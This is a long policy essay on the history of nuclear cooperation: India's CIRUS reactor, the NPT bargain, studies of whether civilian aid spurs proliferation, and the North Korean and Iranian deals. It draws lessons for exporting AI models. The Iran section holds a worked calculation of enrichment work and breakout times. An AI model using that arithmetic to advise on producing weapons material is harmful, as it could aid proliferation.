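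The Canadian paper of 1958 estimated that an NRX would make about 9 kg of plutonium a year, and assumed that a bomb would need 10 kg. Regular audits with occasional visits could not be certain of detecting a diversion smaller than 5 to 10 per cent. A state diverting 5 per cent would need more than 20 years to collect enough for one bomb from an NRX, though only about a year from a large power reactor, so a small research reactor looked fairly safe. But the Canadians recognised that no inspection system could stop a government from seizing a reactor on its own territory, and thought a determined state would probably do that rather than steal a little at a time. On their figures, a state that kept all the plutonium from an NRX would have enough for a bomb in about 13 months.

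Canada settled the fuel terms in February 1960, when the reactor was nearly ready. In a letter to Prime Minister Nehru, the Canadian high commissioner offered up to 100 fuel elements. India would keep the records and inspect itself. Canada could ask for a joint audit, but the two countries would then have to write the report together. The audit would cover only plutonium from Canadian fuel, although the high commissioner admitted that nobody could distinguish it from plutonium made in Indian fuel in the same reactor.

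A Canadian diplomat showed the letter to an American official that April, on condition that he not keep a copy. The American replied that Canada had no safeguards. According to the American's account, published as the National Security Archive's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1960), the diplomat privately agreed that the terms were bad, but said Canada was "so enmeshed" in the project by the time safeguards came up that it had to take what it could get. If Canada had refused, India might have finished the reactor with its own fuel, and the Canadians feared that the reactor would then fail and damage their reputation. Canada's bargaining position therefore weakened as the reactor neared completion.

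CIRUS started up in July 1960. India built a reprocessing plant at the same site, Trombay, to extract the reactor's plutonium, and an American satellite photographed the plant in February 1966. The Canadian paper had identified reprocessing as the likely route to a bomb, since a reprocessing plant was much cheaper than an enrichment plant. Yet the IAEA's first safeguards system, which its board provisionally approved in April 1960, excluded reprocessing plants and covered only reactors producing up to 100 megawatts of heat.

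### What counts as a peaceful explosion

American intelligence analysts concluded in 1964 that India could begin developing nuclear weapons if it chose to. The Hindu reports that they had noticed India frequently changing the fuel in its CIRUS reactor. Plutonium from fuel that spends less time in a reactor is better suited to bombs. Canadian inspectors returned from a June 1968 visit worried that India was heading towards a nuclear device, according to declassified documents described in Firstpost's *US was wary of India's nuclear programme even in 1960s*. India insisted that it could use the technology for any peaceful purpose, including explosions.

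The United States rejected this reading in 1970, telling India that using CIRUS plutonium in an explosive for any purpose would break the promise about heavy water. But American officials had helped make the Indian argument plausible. Their Project Plowshare studied nuclear explosions for digging canals and recovering oil, and the 1959 progress report said that some of these uses could contribute significantly to Atoms for Peace.

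India exploded its device on 18 May 1974 and called it peaceful. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace says that India cheated and now admits it tested a weapon design. An American diplomat took a milder view that day in a cable to his ambassador, *Indian Nuclear Explosion* (Schneider, 1974). He reported that Indian officials had spoken openly of studying peaceful explosions without saying what they would do, and wrote, "We find no dissimulation here." Carnegie's verdict is more persuasive because the test had a weapon purpose, but the original agreements should have excluded explosives. By the time Washington spelled this out, India already had the reactor, the heavy water and the reprocessing plant.

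Canada ended all nuclear cooperation with India, and exporters began to close the gap together. As Carl Robichaud recounts in Asterisk, they agreed in 1974 on a "trigger list" of items that they would export only under IAEA safeguards. A group called the London Club, which became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, began drawing up voluntary guidelines for sensitive exports. These rules still let a buyer accept inspection of an imported reactor while running another without inspection. According to Weiss's *U.S.-India Nuclear Cooperation* (2007), the US Congress closed this loophole for American exports in 1978 by requiring buyers to accept safeguards on all their nuclear facilities. The Nuclear Suppliers Group adopted the same condition for states without nuclear weapons in 1992, 36 years after Canada promised India the reactor.

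None of this recovered what India already had. CIRUS ran until 2010, and one specialist cited in Arms Control Wonk's *CIRUS* (2005) estimated that the reactor had produced between a quarter and a third of India's military plutonium, though such estimates are uncertain. Many of India's power reactors also use Canadian designs, and a supplier that stops delivering fuel cannot take back the knowledge of how a reactor works.

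### Inspectors and bomb-makers

Critics say that Atoms for Peace spread the means to build bombs, and a 1963 forecast by US Defense Secretary Robert McNamara gives this some support. Of the eight states he said might acquire nuclear weapons within a decade, six (Sweden, Australia, Japan, South Africa, West Germany and Israel) had nuclear agreements with the United States by 1959. But countries with the money and scientists to build a bomb were also likely to want reactors, and four of the six never built a bomb. Researchers have since used statistics to try to separate the effect of aid from the ambitions that led countries to seek it.

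The programme's defenders can point to its inspections. By October 1960 American safeguards applied to 62 facilities in 23 countries, and eight governments had said they were willing to discuss transferring this work to the IAEA. When the superpowers agreed in 1965 that the IAEA should verify a non-proliferation treaty, an inspectorate already existed. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 states might have the bomb by the 1970s; today nine do. Robichaud attributes the smaller number mainly to the norm against acquiring nuclear weapons, reinforced by alliances, export controls and the threat of sanctions or force. Atoms for Peace contributed to the norm and the export controls, but much less to the alliances.

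This is a good defence of aid that came with inspectors, but not of CIRUS, which had no safeguards and showed other suppliers the consequences. Canada could argue that India would have refused stricter terms. Canada's 1958 paper listed India, Sweden and France among countries that had cut back their programmes, or paid more to produce their own materials, to avoid safeguards. But the extra cost and delay would have slowed a weapons programme too. India also accepted IAEA safeguards on later imports, including the American-supplied power station at Tarapur and the Canadian-designed one in Rajasthan. Canada might have lost the project by insisting on inspection, but India would not necessarily have rejected its terms permanently.

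### Delivering AI before the checks

A state that exported a general-purpose AI model now would be in much the same position as Canada in 1956. In an essay on Atoms for Peace, Hatz and a co-author point out that the safety of advanced AI is very hard to verify and that AI has no obvious equivalent of weapons-grade material. The supplier might plan to add audits once better methods existed, but by then the recipient could have its own copy of the model and engineers who knew how to modify it, and would have little reason to accept new conditions.

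The supplier should therefore agree on the terms of inspection before it delivers anything, and begin with benefits it can withdraw, such as access to a model that stays on the supplier's computers. The agreement also has to define permitted uses more precisely than "peaceful". A country that receives an AI that finds security holes, and promises to use it only for defence, might break into a rival's network and say it was studying the threat.

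Robichaud draws a more hopeful lesson for AI from the same history, that weak rules can become stronger after a warning. The nuclear rules did, but governments had time to act because the technology was slow to build and use. CIRUS took four years to build, and India took another 14 to explode a device. A recipient can copy an AI model in hours, so a warning may come after the copies have spread. Hatz and her co-author suggest "if-then commitments", which let development continue until tests reveal a capability that the parties have agreed is dangerous. For exports, those tests would have to come before delivery.

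Waiting risks losing the customer to a supplier with fewer conditions, as Washington feared would happen with India in 1960. That risk is worth taking when the product is the weights of an unverified general agent. The supplier has less reason to delay a narrow verified system, since the recipient can check the proof before using it. The remaining danger is that the recipient also has an uninspected system alongside the verified one, much as India kept the CIRUS reactor outside safeguards while accepting them at Tarapur.

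## The Non-Proliferation Treaty: what was exchanged, and whether the exchange produced restraint

When India exploded its nuclear device in 1974, the Non-Proliferation Treaty had been open for signature for six years, and India had refused to sign it. The treaty replaced the separate deals of Atoms for Peace with one set of commitments that nearly every country eventually accepted. Diplomats negotiated it in Geneva between 1965 and 1968, in a disarmament committee that the United States and the Soviet Union co-chaired.

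In August 1967 the two superpowers presented identical drafts. Other states would give up the bomb and keep a right to civilian nuclear energy, but nobody would have a duty to help them use it, and disarmament appeared only in the preamble. States without nuclear weapons wanted more in return. Mexico proposed a duty to share civilian technology and a commitment to disarmament talks, and both ideas reached the final text in weaker wording. The UN disarmament office publishes that text as *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*. Its main articles are:

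| Article | Commitment | Who wanted it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| I | The recognised nuclear powers will not hand over nuclear weapons or help other states to make them | Both superpowers; Moscow worried most about West Germany |
| II | Other members will not make or acquire nuclear weapons | Both superpowers |
| III | Members without nuclear weapons accept IAEA safeguards, and all members export nuclear material only under safeguards | Both superpowers; several West European states resisted, since they already had their own inspectors |
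| IV | All members may use nuclear energy peacefully, and those able to help others will do so | States without nuclear weapons |
| VI | All members will negotiate in good faith towards disarmament | Non-aligned states, including Mexico, Sweden and India |
| X | A member can leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests; after 25 years, members decide how long to extend the treaty | The superpowers wanted the exit clause but no time limit; Italy pressed for a limited term |

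Under the treaty, a country counts as a nuclear-weapon state only if it exploded a device before 1967. The United States, Russia, Britain, France and China qualify, and countries that test later cannot. Articles I and II also cover "other nuclear explosive devices", so no member could defend a test as India did, by calling it peaceful.

### Two different promises

In return for giving up nuclear weapons, states received promises of peaceful nuclear technology in Article IV and eventual disarmament in Article VI. Suppliers can keep the first promise selectively, by selling reactors only to countries they trust. Disarmament benefits every country, including those outside the treaty, so nobody can offer it to a single state as a reward or withhold it from one as a punishment.

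Article IV calls the peaceful use of nuclear energy an "inalienable right" and promises the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. But it does not entitle any member to a particular reactor, price or delivery date. It also leaves open whether the right includes enrichment, which later became the central issue in the dispute with Iran.

A benefit also gives a state a reason to join the treaty only if states outside it cannot get the same benefit. For more than two decades after the treaty took effect, they often could, because the Nuclear Suppliers Group did not require safeguards on all of a buyer's facilities until 1992. In 2008 the group exempted India from that rule, and India gained access to foreign reactors and fuel while keeping its bombs. A government deciding whether to join could reasonably conclude that the extra technology was worth rather little.

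The disarmament promise has caused more resentment. Article VI sets no timetable for disarmament, which only the states with nuclear weapons can carry out. The United States and Russia have dismantled most of their Cold War warheads, but all five nuclear powers recognised by the treaty still have arsenals. Scheinman (2021), a former American non-proliferation envoy, writes that the members still have not settled how disarmament relates to non-proliferation. Some attribute the patchy progress to bad faith, while others blame relations between the major powers.

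For 25 years the states without nuclear weapons had some leverage, because the treaty was due for renewal in 1995. At the 1990 review conference Mexico led a group that wanted a ban on nuclear tests before agreeing to any extension. The United States then campaigned heavily for a permanent treaty, and one State Department office arranged flights and hotels so that Pacific island delegates could vote in New York. The members extended the treaty indefinitely and without conditions. Governments signed a test-ban treaty the following year, but it has never entered into force. In 2017 more than 120 states adopted a treaty banning nuclear weapons, and no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

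This history shows the risk of relying on rewards that come late. In Dalrymple's ten-year example, most of the value of restraint comes from the unrestricted AI that players expect once the restriction ends. If a few leading states could decide when the restriction ended, the others would be relying on a promise much like Article VI.

### Membership and the 2026 conference

About 190 states belong to the treaty. Nine countries have nuclear weapons: the five recognised powers; India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined; and North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003. The Washington think tank CSIS, in *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, points out that no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its safeguards, but lists Iraq, Libya, Syria, Iran and North Korea as members that pursued weapons-related work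 in secret.

Members meet about every five years to review the treaty, and they adopt a final document only if everyone agrees. They last adopted one in 2010. The 2015 and 2022 conferences ended without one, as did the most recent, which closed in New York on 22 May 2026 after four weeks of talks. Its president, Do Hung Viet, called the third failure in a row "disastrous for this regime", according to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026).

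Observers give different causes for the breakdown. A press release from the same association, *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026), attributed it mainly to references to Iran's nuclear programme that the United States apparently insisted on including. Jiji Press, in *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document* (2026), reported differences over disarmament. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) blamed both the Iran war and the five recognised powers' resistance to serious disarmament talks. These accounts are compatible, since the press release also complained of the five powers' intransigence. *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (Elbahtimy, 2026) suggests that the delegates came very close to an agreement.

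A failed conference is weak evidence that members are about to seek the bomb, because one government can block a text that all the others support. The conferences of 1980 and 1990 also ended without consensus, yet many states joined the treaty in the early 1990s, including France, China and South Africa, which had dismantled its own weapons. Kimball (2026), in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, describes support for the treaty as strong in words and weak in follow-through. This suggests that governments value the treaty even though they think others have broken its promises, which raises the question of how much those promises ever contributed to their restraint.

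### Whether civilian help restrains or tempts

In a statistical study, *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) analysed more than 2,000 bilateral civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. He found that countries receiving help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to complete a bomb, especially if they also faced security threats. Even seemingly harmless help, such as training scientists, raised the risk. He argues that a country that already has the skills can build a bomb more cheaply, so its leaders are more tempted to do so when a threat appears.

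Fuhrmann's 2012 book, *Atomic Assistance*, extended the argument by separating the agreements by type. Agreements on nuclear power were also associated with a higher likelihood that the recipient would seek weapons. If he is right, suppliers under Article IV helped create the danger that Article II was meant to prevent.

Four scholars replied to Fuhrmann's article in a published exchange, *Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues, 2010). One of them, Matthew Kroenig, had studied a much narrower kind of help. His book *Exporting the Bomb* (2010) concerns "sensitive" assistance, meaning the transfer of enrichment technology, reprocessing technology or bomb designs. He found that states receiving it, such as Israel, which got a reprocessing plant from France in the late 1950s, were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons. Suppliers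 could address this danger without ending civilian trade, whereas on Fuhrmann's account they would have to reconsider almost all their nuclear exports.

Brown and Kaplow (2014) studied the IAEA's technical cooperation programmes for its members, which are perhaps the most direct fulfilment of the peaceful-use promise. According to Gartzke and Kroenig (2014), they wanted to show that a country interested in the bomb can get technology from sources other than nuclear-capable states. Brown and Kaplow found that states receiving technical aid on the nuclear fuel cycle were more likely to pursue weapons. Their result gives no reason to worry about the agency's work in medicine or farming.

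Hymans (2011) argues that civilian nuclear cooperation can "subtly but seriously hamper" the growth of weapons capacity in developing countries. That would make Atoms for Peace safer than its critics believe, but suppliers could hardly use this effect to persuade countries to accept their aid.

The main challenge to Fuhrmann comes from Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*. Miller ignored agreements and research reactors and looked only at countries that were building or running reactors to generate electricity. His data cover the years 1954 to 2000, with one observation for each country in each year. The number of weapons programmes that began in each group follows from his percentages:

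| Country's situation that year | Observations | Programmes started | Rate per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No power reactor running | 5,606 | 14 | 0.25% |
| Power reactor running | 592 | 1 | 0.17% |
| No power reactor running or under construction | 5,418 | 11 | 0.20% |
| Power reactor running or under construction | 780 | 4 | 0.51% |

Countries with a working reactor started weapons programmes slightly less often than other countries. If reactors under construction are included, countries with reactors started them more than twice as often as the rest, but a gap that large could arise by chance about one time in ten. Countries with reactors also tend to be richer and more industrial, which makes a bomb easier to build. When Miller allowed for wealth and industry, having a reactor running or under construction multiplied the odds of starting a weapons programme by 1.4, which he could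 not distinguish from no effect. Having an industrial economy multiplied the odds by about 7. In seven of his nine such models, countries with energy programmes were less likely to seek the bomb.

Four weapons programmes are a small sample. One of them, Iran's, began while work on the country's power reactor was halted. Miller acknowledges that such rare events limit his tests, but argues that a strong effect of the kind critics expect should still have appeared. His results are good evidence against a very large effect, but they cannot rule out a moderate one.

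He also asked whether a power programme helped countries that were already seeking weapons. Of the nine countries with a programme, four succeeded (France, India, Pakistan and South Africa), or about 44 per cent. Of the eight without one, three succeeded (China, Israel and North Korea), or about 38 per cent. This small difference depends on how one classifies North Korea, where an international consortium briefly began building a power reactor. If North Korea is counted as having a programme, the success rates become 50 per cent with a programme and about 29 per cent without one.

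Miller argues that reactors have not done more to spread weapons, despite the overlap in technology, because they attract attention. He used 60 declassified American intelligence assessments of 15 countries that were seeking weapons. Analysts underestimated the weapons programme in about 15 per cent of assessments where the country had a power programme and 52 per cent where it did not. They also overestimated the first group far more often, so they were more alarmed but not much more accurate. These assessments may not be typical, since officials chose which to release. The United States imposed sanctions on countries seeking weapons in 29 per cent of the years in which they had a power programme, compared with 9 per cent of other years.

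Miller and Fuhrmann disagree less than their titles suggest, because they classify many of the same countries differently. More than 20 states signed agreements on nuclear power but never began building a power reactor. They include Australia, Egypt, Iraq, Libya and Syria, which all sought the bomb at some point. Fuhrmann counts these states as having received help, although not always before they sought weapons, while Miller counts them as having no energy programme. Miller's definition also excludes India's CIRUS because it was a research reactor.

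The two findings fit together if different kinds of help have different effects. Training scientists or supplying a small reactor gives a country skills. A country that gets much of its electricity from imported fuel has those skills too, but it could also lose the fuel if it sought weapons.

### Who signs, and who asks for help

All these studies face a selection problem. Governments choose whether to seek nuclear aid and whether to sign the treaty, and their reasons may also determine whether they seek the bomb. In that case, aid and treaty membership would be correlated with whether governments seek the bomb even if neither had any effect.

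Suppose there are 100 states, of which 20 want the bomb, and half of those 20 start a programme whatever anyone does. Most of the states that want the bomb stay out of the treaty and ask for civilian help, as preparation or as cover. Most of the others sign, and fewer of them ask for help:

| Group | States | Want the bomb | Start a programme | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Signed the treaty | 80 | 4 | 2 | 2.5% |
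| Did not sign | 20 | 16 | 8 | 40% |
| Received help | 40 | 16 | 8 | 20% |
| Received no help | 60 | 4 | 2 | 3.3% |

By assumption, neither the treaty nor civilian help changed what any state did, yet the treaty seems to make a weapons programme 16 times less likely and civilian help seems to make one six times more likely.

CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* describes three kinds of state that researchers cannot tell apart using real data. Some never wanted the bomb and signed gladly. Others wanted it but signed because of pressure from allies, the offer of technology or fear of becoming outcasts, and then came under inspection. In the third group, one government signed and a later one regretted it but could not expel the inspectors without revealing its plans. States in all three groups have good reason to claim that they never wanted the bomb.

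The treaty restrained only the second and third groups, and technology is just one of the reasons CSIS gives for the second group's decision. Similarly, if most of the states that join an AI trade had no plans to build advanced agents, a long list of signatories would be weak evidence that the trade works.

In *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* (2009), Fuhrmann used the same agreements to study why governments give nuclear help. He found that their reasons had much to do with alliances, and he found very little support for the idea that they were following non-proliferation norms. Despite the treaty's bargain, then, help did not go mainly to states that had earned it through restraint, and much of it followed friendly relations that would have existed without the treaty.

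The most careful attempt to deal with selection on the treaty side is a 2016 study by Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu. Earlier research was inconclusive: of 13 statistical studies, six found less proliferation among treaty members and seven found mixed results or no clear relationship. Fuhrmann and Lupu first estimated how likely each country was to ratify in a given year, using what they knew about it. They then matched members with non-members that had looked similarly likely to join. A non-member had an estimated 6.65 per cent chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, and a member had a 1.14 per cent chance, so membership seems to have cut the risk by more than four-fifths. (These figures are not comparable with Miller's, which count only the years in which programmes began.)

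Matching accounts only for differences that researchers can see, and governments try to hide any wish for the bomb. CSIS considers this a real weakness, but reports that a hidden factor would have to be quite large to reverse the result. The study is therefore fairly strong evidence that the treaty restrains some of its members, but much weaker evidence that the peaceful-use bargain does. Membership also brings inspections, the risk of exposure and a public promise that is awkward to break, and a state could respond to all of these without caring about reactors.

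### Allies, threats, money and domestic politics

Another possible explanation for restraint, besides the treaty, is that the superpowers stopped their own allies and clients from acquiring nuclear weapons. China's 1964 test surprised both Washington and Moscow and gave them a common interest in preventing others from going nuclear. Coe and Vaynman (2015) built a formal model of this collusion, in which each superpower restrains its own side. CSIS finds the model convincing for the Cold War but notes that the treaty kept gaining members after the Soviet Union collapsed. Moscow could no longer have forced anyone to join by then, so superpower pressure cannot be the full explanation.

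Protection by an ally is another explanation for restraint. Japan has lived under the American nuclear umbrella since the Cold War, and a country that expects the United States to defend it has less need for its own bomb. This explanation works less well for Sweden, Switzerland and Yugoslavia, which considered nuclear weapons and decided against them without belonging to NATO or the Warsaw Pact.

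Cost explains why many poor countries never tried to build a bomb, and Miller's result on industrial capacity supports this explanation. But dozens of states could now afford a bomb and have not built one, while Pakistan and North Korea built theirs despite being poor. Domestic politics may account for some of the difference. Miller writes that Japan's nuclear industry became a powerful opponent of any weapons effort, partly because a bomb would endanger its foreign trade. After North Korea's 2006 test, industry officials opposed even discussing a Japanese bomb because they feared the discussion would endanger their plans to reprocess spent fuel.

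These explanations overlap, and civilian technology plays a part in several of them. Sweden set up its nuclear energy programme in the late 1940s partly to obtain plutonium for weapons, but the programme ended up making a bomb harder to build. By the early 1960s its planned reactors relied on American heavy water, and using them for bombs would have violated the spirit of Sweden's agreement with Washington. Sweden would also have needed a reprocessing plant, which it could not justify on civilian grounds until about 1975. Officials then decided that reactors running on enriched uranium would be cheaper. The United States would supply the fuel subject to American inspections, and it kept the price low to encourage that choice.

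Taiwan and South Korea began weapons programmes and then, in the 1970s, nuclear energy programmes. At a 1977 meeting, most of the Taiwanese officials present argued for accepting American demands, because nuclear plants would soon supply half the island's electricity and the United States controlled the fuel. Canada threatened to withhold reactors from South Korea unless the country gave up a planned reprocessing plant. Both governments abandoned their weapons programmes by the end of the decade. Taiwan had ratified the treaty in 1970, but ratification alone had not stopped its weapons programme.

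These cases are the best evidence that civilian benefits can produce restraint, but the United States also threatened to withdraw its military protection and foreign aid, and Miller accepts that these threats were crucial. No one can say whether a fuel cut-off would have been enough without them. Miller also calls Japan, Sweden, Taiwan and South Korea relatively easy cases, since all four were allies or friends of the United States.

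Some suppliers were unwilling to use the leverage they had. The United States sanctioned India and Pakistan in the late 1970s but waived the sanctions when other interests seemed more important. France escaped sanctions because it built its bomb before the United States took a firm line. Many of the sanctions on South Africa were aimed at apartheid, so its leaders saw little point in giving up the bomb to have them lifted. A threat to withdraw a benefit works only if the recipient believes that the supplier will carry it out and that complying will restore the benefit.

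### How much the peaceful-use promise can bear

In 2017 only 31 countries had working nuclear power programmes, so about five-sixths of the treaty's members had accepted its restrictions without getting the electricity that Eisenhower advertised. Some valued nuclear medicine or hoped to build reactors later. Many probably had no wish for a bomb and gave up very little by signing. The evidence therefore does not support the simple version of the bargain, in which states gave up the bomb because they wanted reactors.

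The promise was still useful. It helped diplomats present an unequal treaty as an exchange, and it let governments without weapons sign without seeming to accept permanent technical inferiority. States that were unlikely to build a bomb still mattered, because a nearly universal treaty made the remaining cases stand out and gave inspectors access almost everywhere. But bringing in willing states is different from changing the mind of a government that wants the bomb.

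For those harder cases, dependence on continued supply seems to have mattered more than the original gift. Only 12 countries made fuel rods for the most common type of power reactor in 2017, and 11 of them belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, so a government that lost its supplier could not easily find another with looser rules. The threat of losing supply still worked best alongside military protection and other pressure.

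This strengthens the case for trading AI services that a supplier can cut off, though the threat of a cutoff might need to be combined with other pressure.

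## North Korea in 1994 and Iran in 2015: benefits traded with a single state

The NPT makes the same offer to every member, including the many that never wanted a bomb. In 1994 and 2015 the United States and its partners bargained with one distrusted government at a time, over particular machines and with set dates. North Korea was to get reactors, oil and better relations in return for giving up its plutonium programme. Iran got relief from sanctions in return for limits on enrichment. Each deal lasted some years and collapsed after a new American president took office.

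### Reactors in return for a freeze

In 1993 North Korea announced that it would leave the NPT, after the IAEA challenged its account of how much plutonium it had made. Its one working reactor, at Yongbyon, could produce enough plutonium for up to one bomb a year. Two larger reactors under construction would have raised that to about thirty, according to *Normalization by Other Means* (Lawrence, 2020). The dispute nearly led to war before North Korea and the United States signed the *Agreed Framework* in October 1994.

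North Korea agreed to freeze all three reactors within a month, under IAEA monitoring, and eventually to dismantle them. The United States would organise a consortium to build two light-water reactors, with a combined output of 2,000 megawatts and a target date of 2003. Until the first of these was running, North Korea would receive 500,000 tons of heavy fuel oil a year. The two governments would also move towards normal relations.

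A light-water reactor uses ordinary water and low-enriched fuel. It still makes plutonium, but Aoki (2017) explains in *KEDO* that diverting it to weapons is harder, and that North Korea could not make the fuel itself. The operator also has to shut the reactor down to unload it, and satellites can detect the shutdown. If North Korea had come to depend on the new reactors, it would have risked losing much of its electricity by building a bomb, a risk Taiwan also faced in the 1970s.

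Plutonium was also North Korea's only bargaining chip. If it had given everything up at once, Washington would have had little reason to keep its own promises. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, in which both sides want a bargain but one will later gain by breaking it. The negotiators tried to solve it by spreading the concessions out. North Korea would accept full inspection once much of the first new reactor was built, but before its key nuclear parts arrived. It would start sending its spent fuel abroad as those parts came in, and would finish dismantling its old reactors only when the second new one was complete.

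Fossil-fuel power stations would have been cheaper and quicker to build than nuclear reactors, and easier to connect to North Korea's weak grid. Lawrence thinks both governments chose reactors because they would tie the Americans to North Korea for decades. Gallucci told him the project would have left the United States "hardwired in". Two other American officials Lawrence interviewed, Mitchell Reiss and Gary Samore, thought the reactors were simply what North Korea demanded. But the two sides also argued at length over whether the reactors would count as American or South Korean. Lawrence's explanation seems better because this distinction mattered a great deal for which country was committed, but made no difference to the electricity supply.

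### Late oil and unfinished reactors

The consortium, called KEDO, expected the reactors to cost $4.6 billion. South Korea offered 70 per cent of this and Japan about $1 billion, while the United States took the lead in paying for the oil. Weeks after the signing, Republicans, most of whom opposed the deal, won control of Congress. The Clinton administration promised them that the American share would not exceed $30 million a year. By 2002 the oil alone cost more than $100 million a year, according to the Congressional Research Service (2002). KEDO looked for other donors, but the shipments were often late.

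The reactors fell much further behind. KEDO had to remove four million cubic metres of rock and soil from a mountain and build a port, roads and housing before it could start on the first one. Japan, a KEDO member, also held up the work because an environmental report used the Korean name for the sea between Japan and Korea, and again over American standards for concrete anchors. Jun's *Obstacles to the KEDO LWR Project* records that KEDO completed its financing only in early 2000. Workers poured the first concrete in August 2002, and by then nobody expected electricity before 2008. Even one reactor would have been too large for the North Korean grid. Upgrading the grid would have cost over $1 billion, which no KEDO member wanted to pay.

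Meanwhile North Korea had revived its work on enrichment, which could give it bomb material without using the frozen reactors. American officials confronted it in October 2002 and reported that it had admitted to a secret programme. North Korea has repeatedly denied making that admission, according to the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Chronology*. The programme certainly existed by 2010, when North Korea showed visiting American scientists a plant with about 2,000 centrifuges. But in November 2002, American intelligence estimated that North Korea was at least three years from operating an enrichment plant, according to the Nautilus Institute's *DPRK Briefing Book*.

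The plutonium freeze was still in force, so the Bush administration could have kept it while negotiating over enrichment, but some officials did not want to. John Bolton, then in charge of arms control at the State Department, later called the intelligence "the hammer I had been looking for", according to the Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-North Korean Agreed Framework at a Glance*. KEDO stopped the oil shipments in November. North Korea announced in December that it would restart its plants, expelled the inspectors at the end of the month, and declared in January 2003 that it was leaving the NPT.

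North Korea could move quickly because about 8,000 spent fuel rods were still at Yongbyon. The United States had paid to pack them into containers, but North Korea did not have to send them abroad until the reactor parts arrived. The Congressional Research Service (2006) reported that by 2004 American officials thought North Korea had probably extracted plutonium from most or all of the rods and might have made four to six bombs. KEDO cancelled the reactors on 31 May 2006, after America's allies had spent nearly $2 billion. North Korea tested its first bomb on 9 October that year.

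### Cheating or hedging

Lawrence reads North Korea's enrichment work as a hedge against the failure of the deal, though many American analysts concluded that the country had always meant to cheat. The work seems to have lain dormant until 1997, when the oil and the reactors were already late. Lawrence also points out that cheating from the start would have been an odd plan, because North Korea would have given up a plutonium programme that was nearly ready to expand to gain time for an enrichment programme that barely existed.

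The timing of North Korea's enrichment work fits a hedge, but it also fits a government that waited until inspectors were busy elsewhere. Even a hedge could still be a violation, because the two Koreas had agreed in 1992 not to enrich uranium and the Agreed Framework committed North Korea to carrying out that agreement. For anyone designing a new deal, the motive matters less than the limits of the inspections. Inspectors were watching the frozen plutonium plants, where they could not have found a centrifuge workshop.

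The freeze nevertheless achieved a lot. The two larger reactors decayed beyond use, and Lawrence calculates that North Korea gave up more than 98 per cent of its emerging plutonium complex. That figure overstates the achievement because it counts reactors that never ran, but no later policy has done as well. Hecker and Serbin (2021), in *North Korea Hinge Points*, give rough estimates of how many bombs North Korea had material for: none in 2000, four to six in 2008, about 25 in 2016 and about 45 in 2020. In November 2026 the IAEA said that North Korea had extended an enrichment plant at Yongbyon (AsiaOne, *IAEA says North Korea is expanding uranium-enrichment plant at Yongbyon*, 2026). Inspectors have had no access since 2009.

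### What Iran accepted

An Iranian opposition group revealed secret nuclear work in 2002, and years of inspections, sanctions and talks followed. In July 2015 Iran reached a deal with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action. The centrifuge limit comes from the text in USIP's *The Final Deal*. An analysis by the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, sets out the others:

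| Subject | Limit | Duration |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Centrifuges enriching uranium at Natanz | 5,060, all of the first generation | 10 years |
| Enrichment level | 3.67% uranium-235 | 15 years |
| Stockpile | 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride, containing about 200 kg of uranium | 15 years |
| Underground site at Fordow | No uranium enrichment | 15 years |
| Advanced centrifuges | Iran may start building and storing them, but not yet use them for production | From year 8 |

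Iran also accepted much closer inspection. In January 2016, after the IAEA had confirmed Iran's first steps, the United States, the European Union and the United Nations lifted their main nuclear sanctions. The deal also promised some civilian nuclear cooperation, but Iran mainly wanted trade and access to money. Governments can deliver those in a day, whereas KEDO took seven years to start pouring concrete for North Korea's reactors.

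The Obama administration wanted the limits to keep Iran's breakout time, counted from any decision to break the deal, at about a year.

### Why low enrichment is most of the work

Engineers measure enrichment in separative work units, which reflect how much uranium a plant processes and how thoroughly it separates the isotopes. A kilogram of uranium in which a fraction *x* is uranium-235 has a "value" of (2*x* − 1) ln(*x*/(1 − *x*)). The separative work is the total value of the product and waste minus the value of the uranium fed in.

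The IAEA's significant quantity for highly enriched uranium is 25 kg of uranium-235, the amount in about 28 kg of uranium enriched to 90 per cent. The table shows what a state needs to make that much from different starting materials. It assumes that the first stage discards waste containing 0.3 per cent uranium-235, and that later stages return their waste at the natural level for reuse.

| Starting material | Uranium needed | Work still to do | Share of work already done |
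| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Natural, 0.7% | 6,060 kg | 5,360 units | None |
| 3.67% | 840 kg | 1,460 units | 73% |
| 20% | 130 kg | 430 units | 92% |
| 60% | 42 kg | 110 units | 98% |

The plant starts with six tonnes of natural uranium, but only 42 kg is left to process by the time enrichment reaches 60 per cent.

A limit on the enrichment level does little without a limit on the stockpile. Suppose each first-generation centrifuge does 0.9 units of separative work a year, so 5,060 of them do about 4,550. Starting from natural uranium, they would take about 14 months to make enough for a bomb. Starting from the permitted 200 kg of uranium at 3.67 per cent, they would take just under 12 months. If Iran had 840 kg at that level, they would take less than four months, although none of it would exceed the enrichment limit for reactor fuel. Starting from 42 kg at 60 per cent, they would take nine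 days.

These figures cover only the bomb material. Rearranging the centrifuges and building a weapon would take longer.

### Does the treaty include a right to enrich?

American governments had long wanted Iran to buy its nuclear fuel abroad and not enrich uranium at all, because any permitted enrichment would shorten its breakout time. Iran replied that the NPT already gave it the right to make its own fuel. Article IV protects the "production" and use of nuclear energy for peaceful purposes but does not mention enrichment. Iran can also point to Japan, Germany, the Netherlands and Brazil, which enrich uranium and belong to the treaty as states without nuclear weapons.

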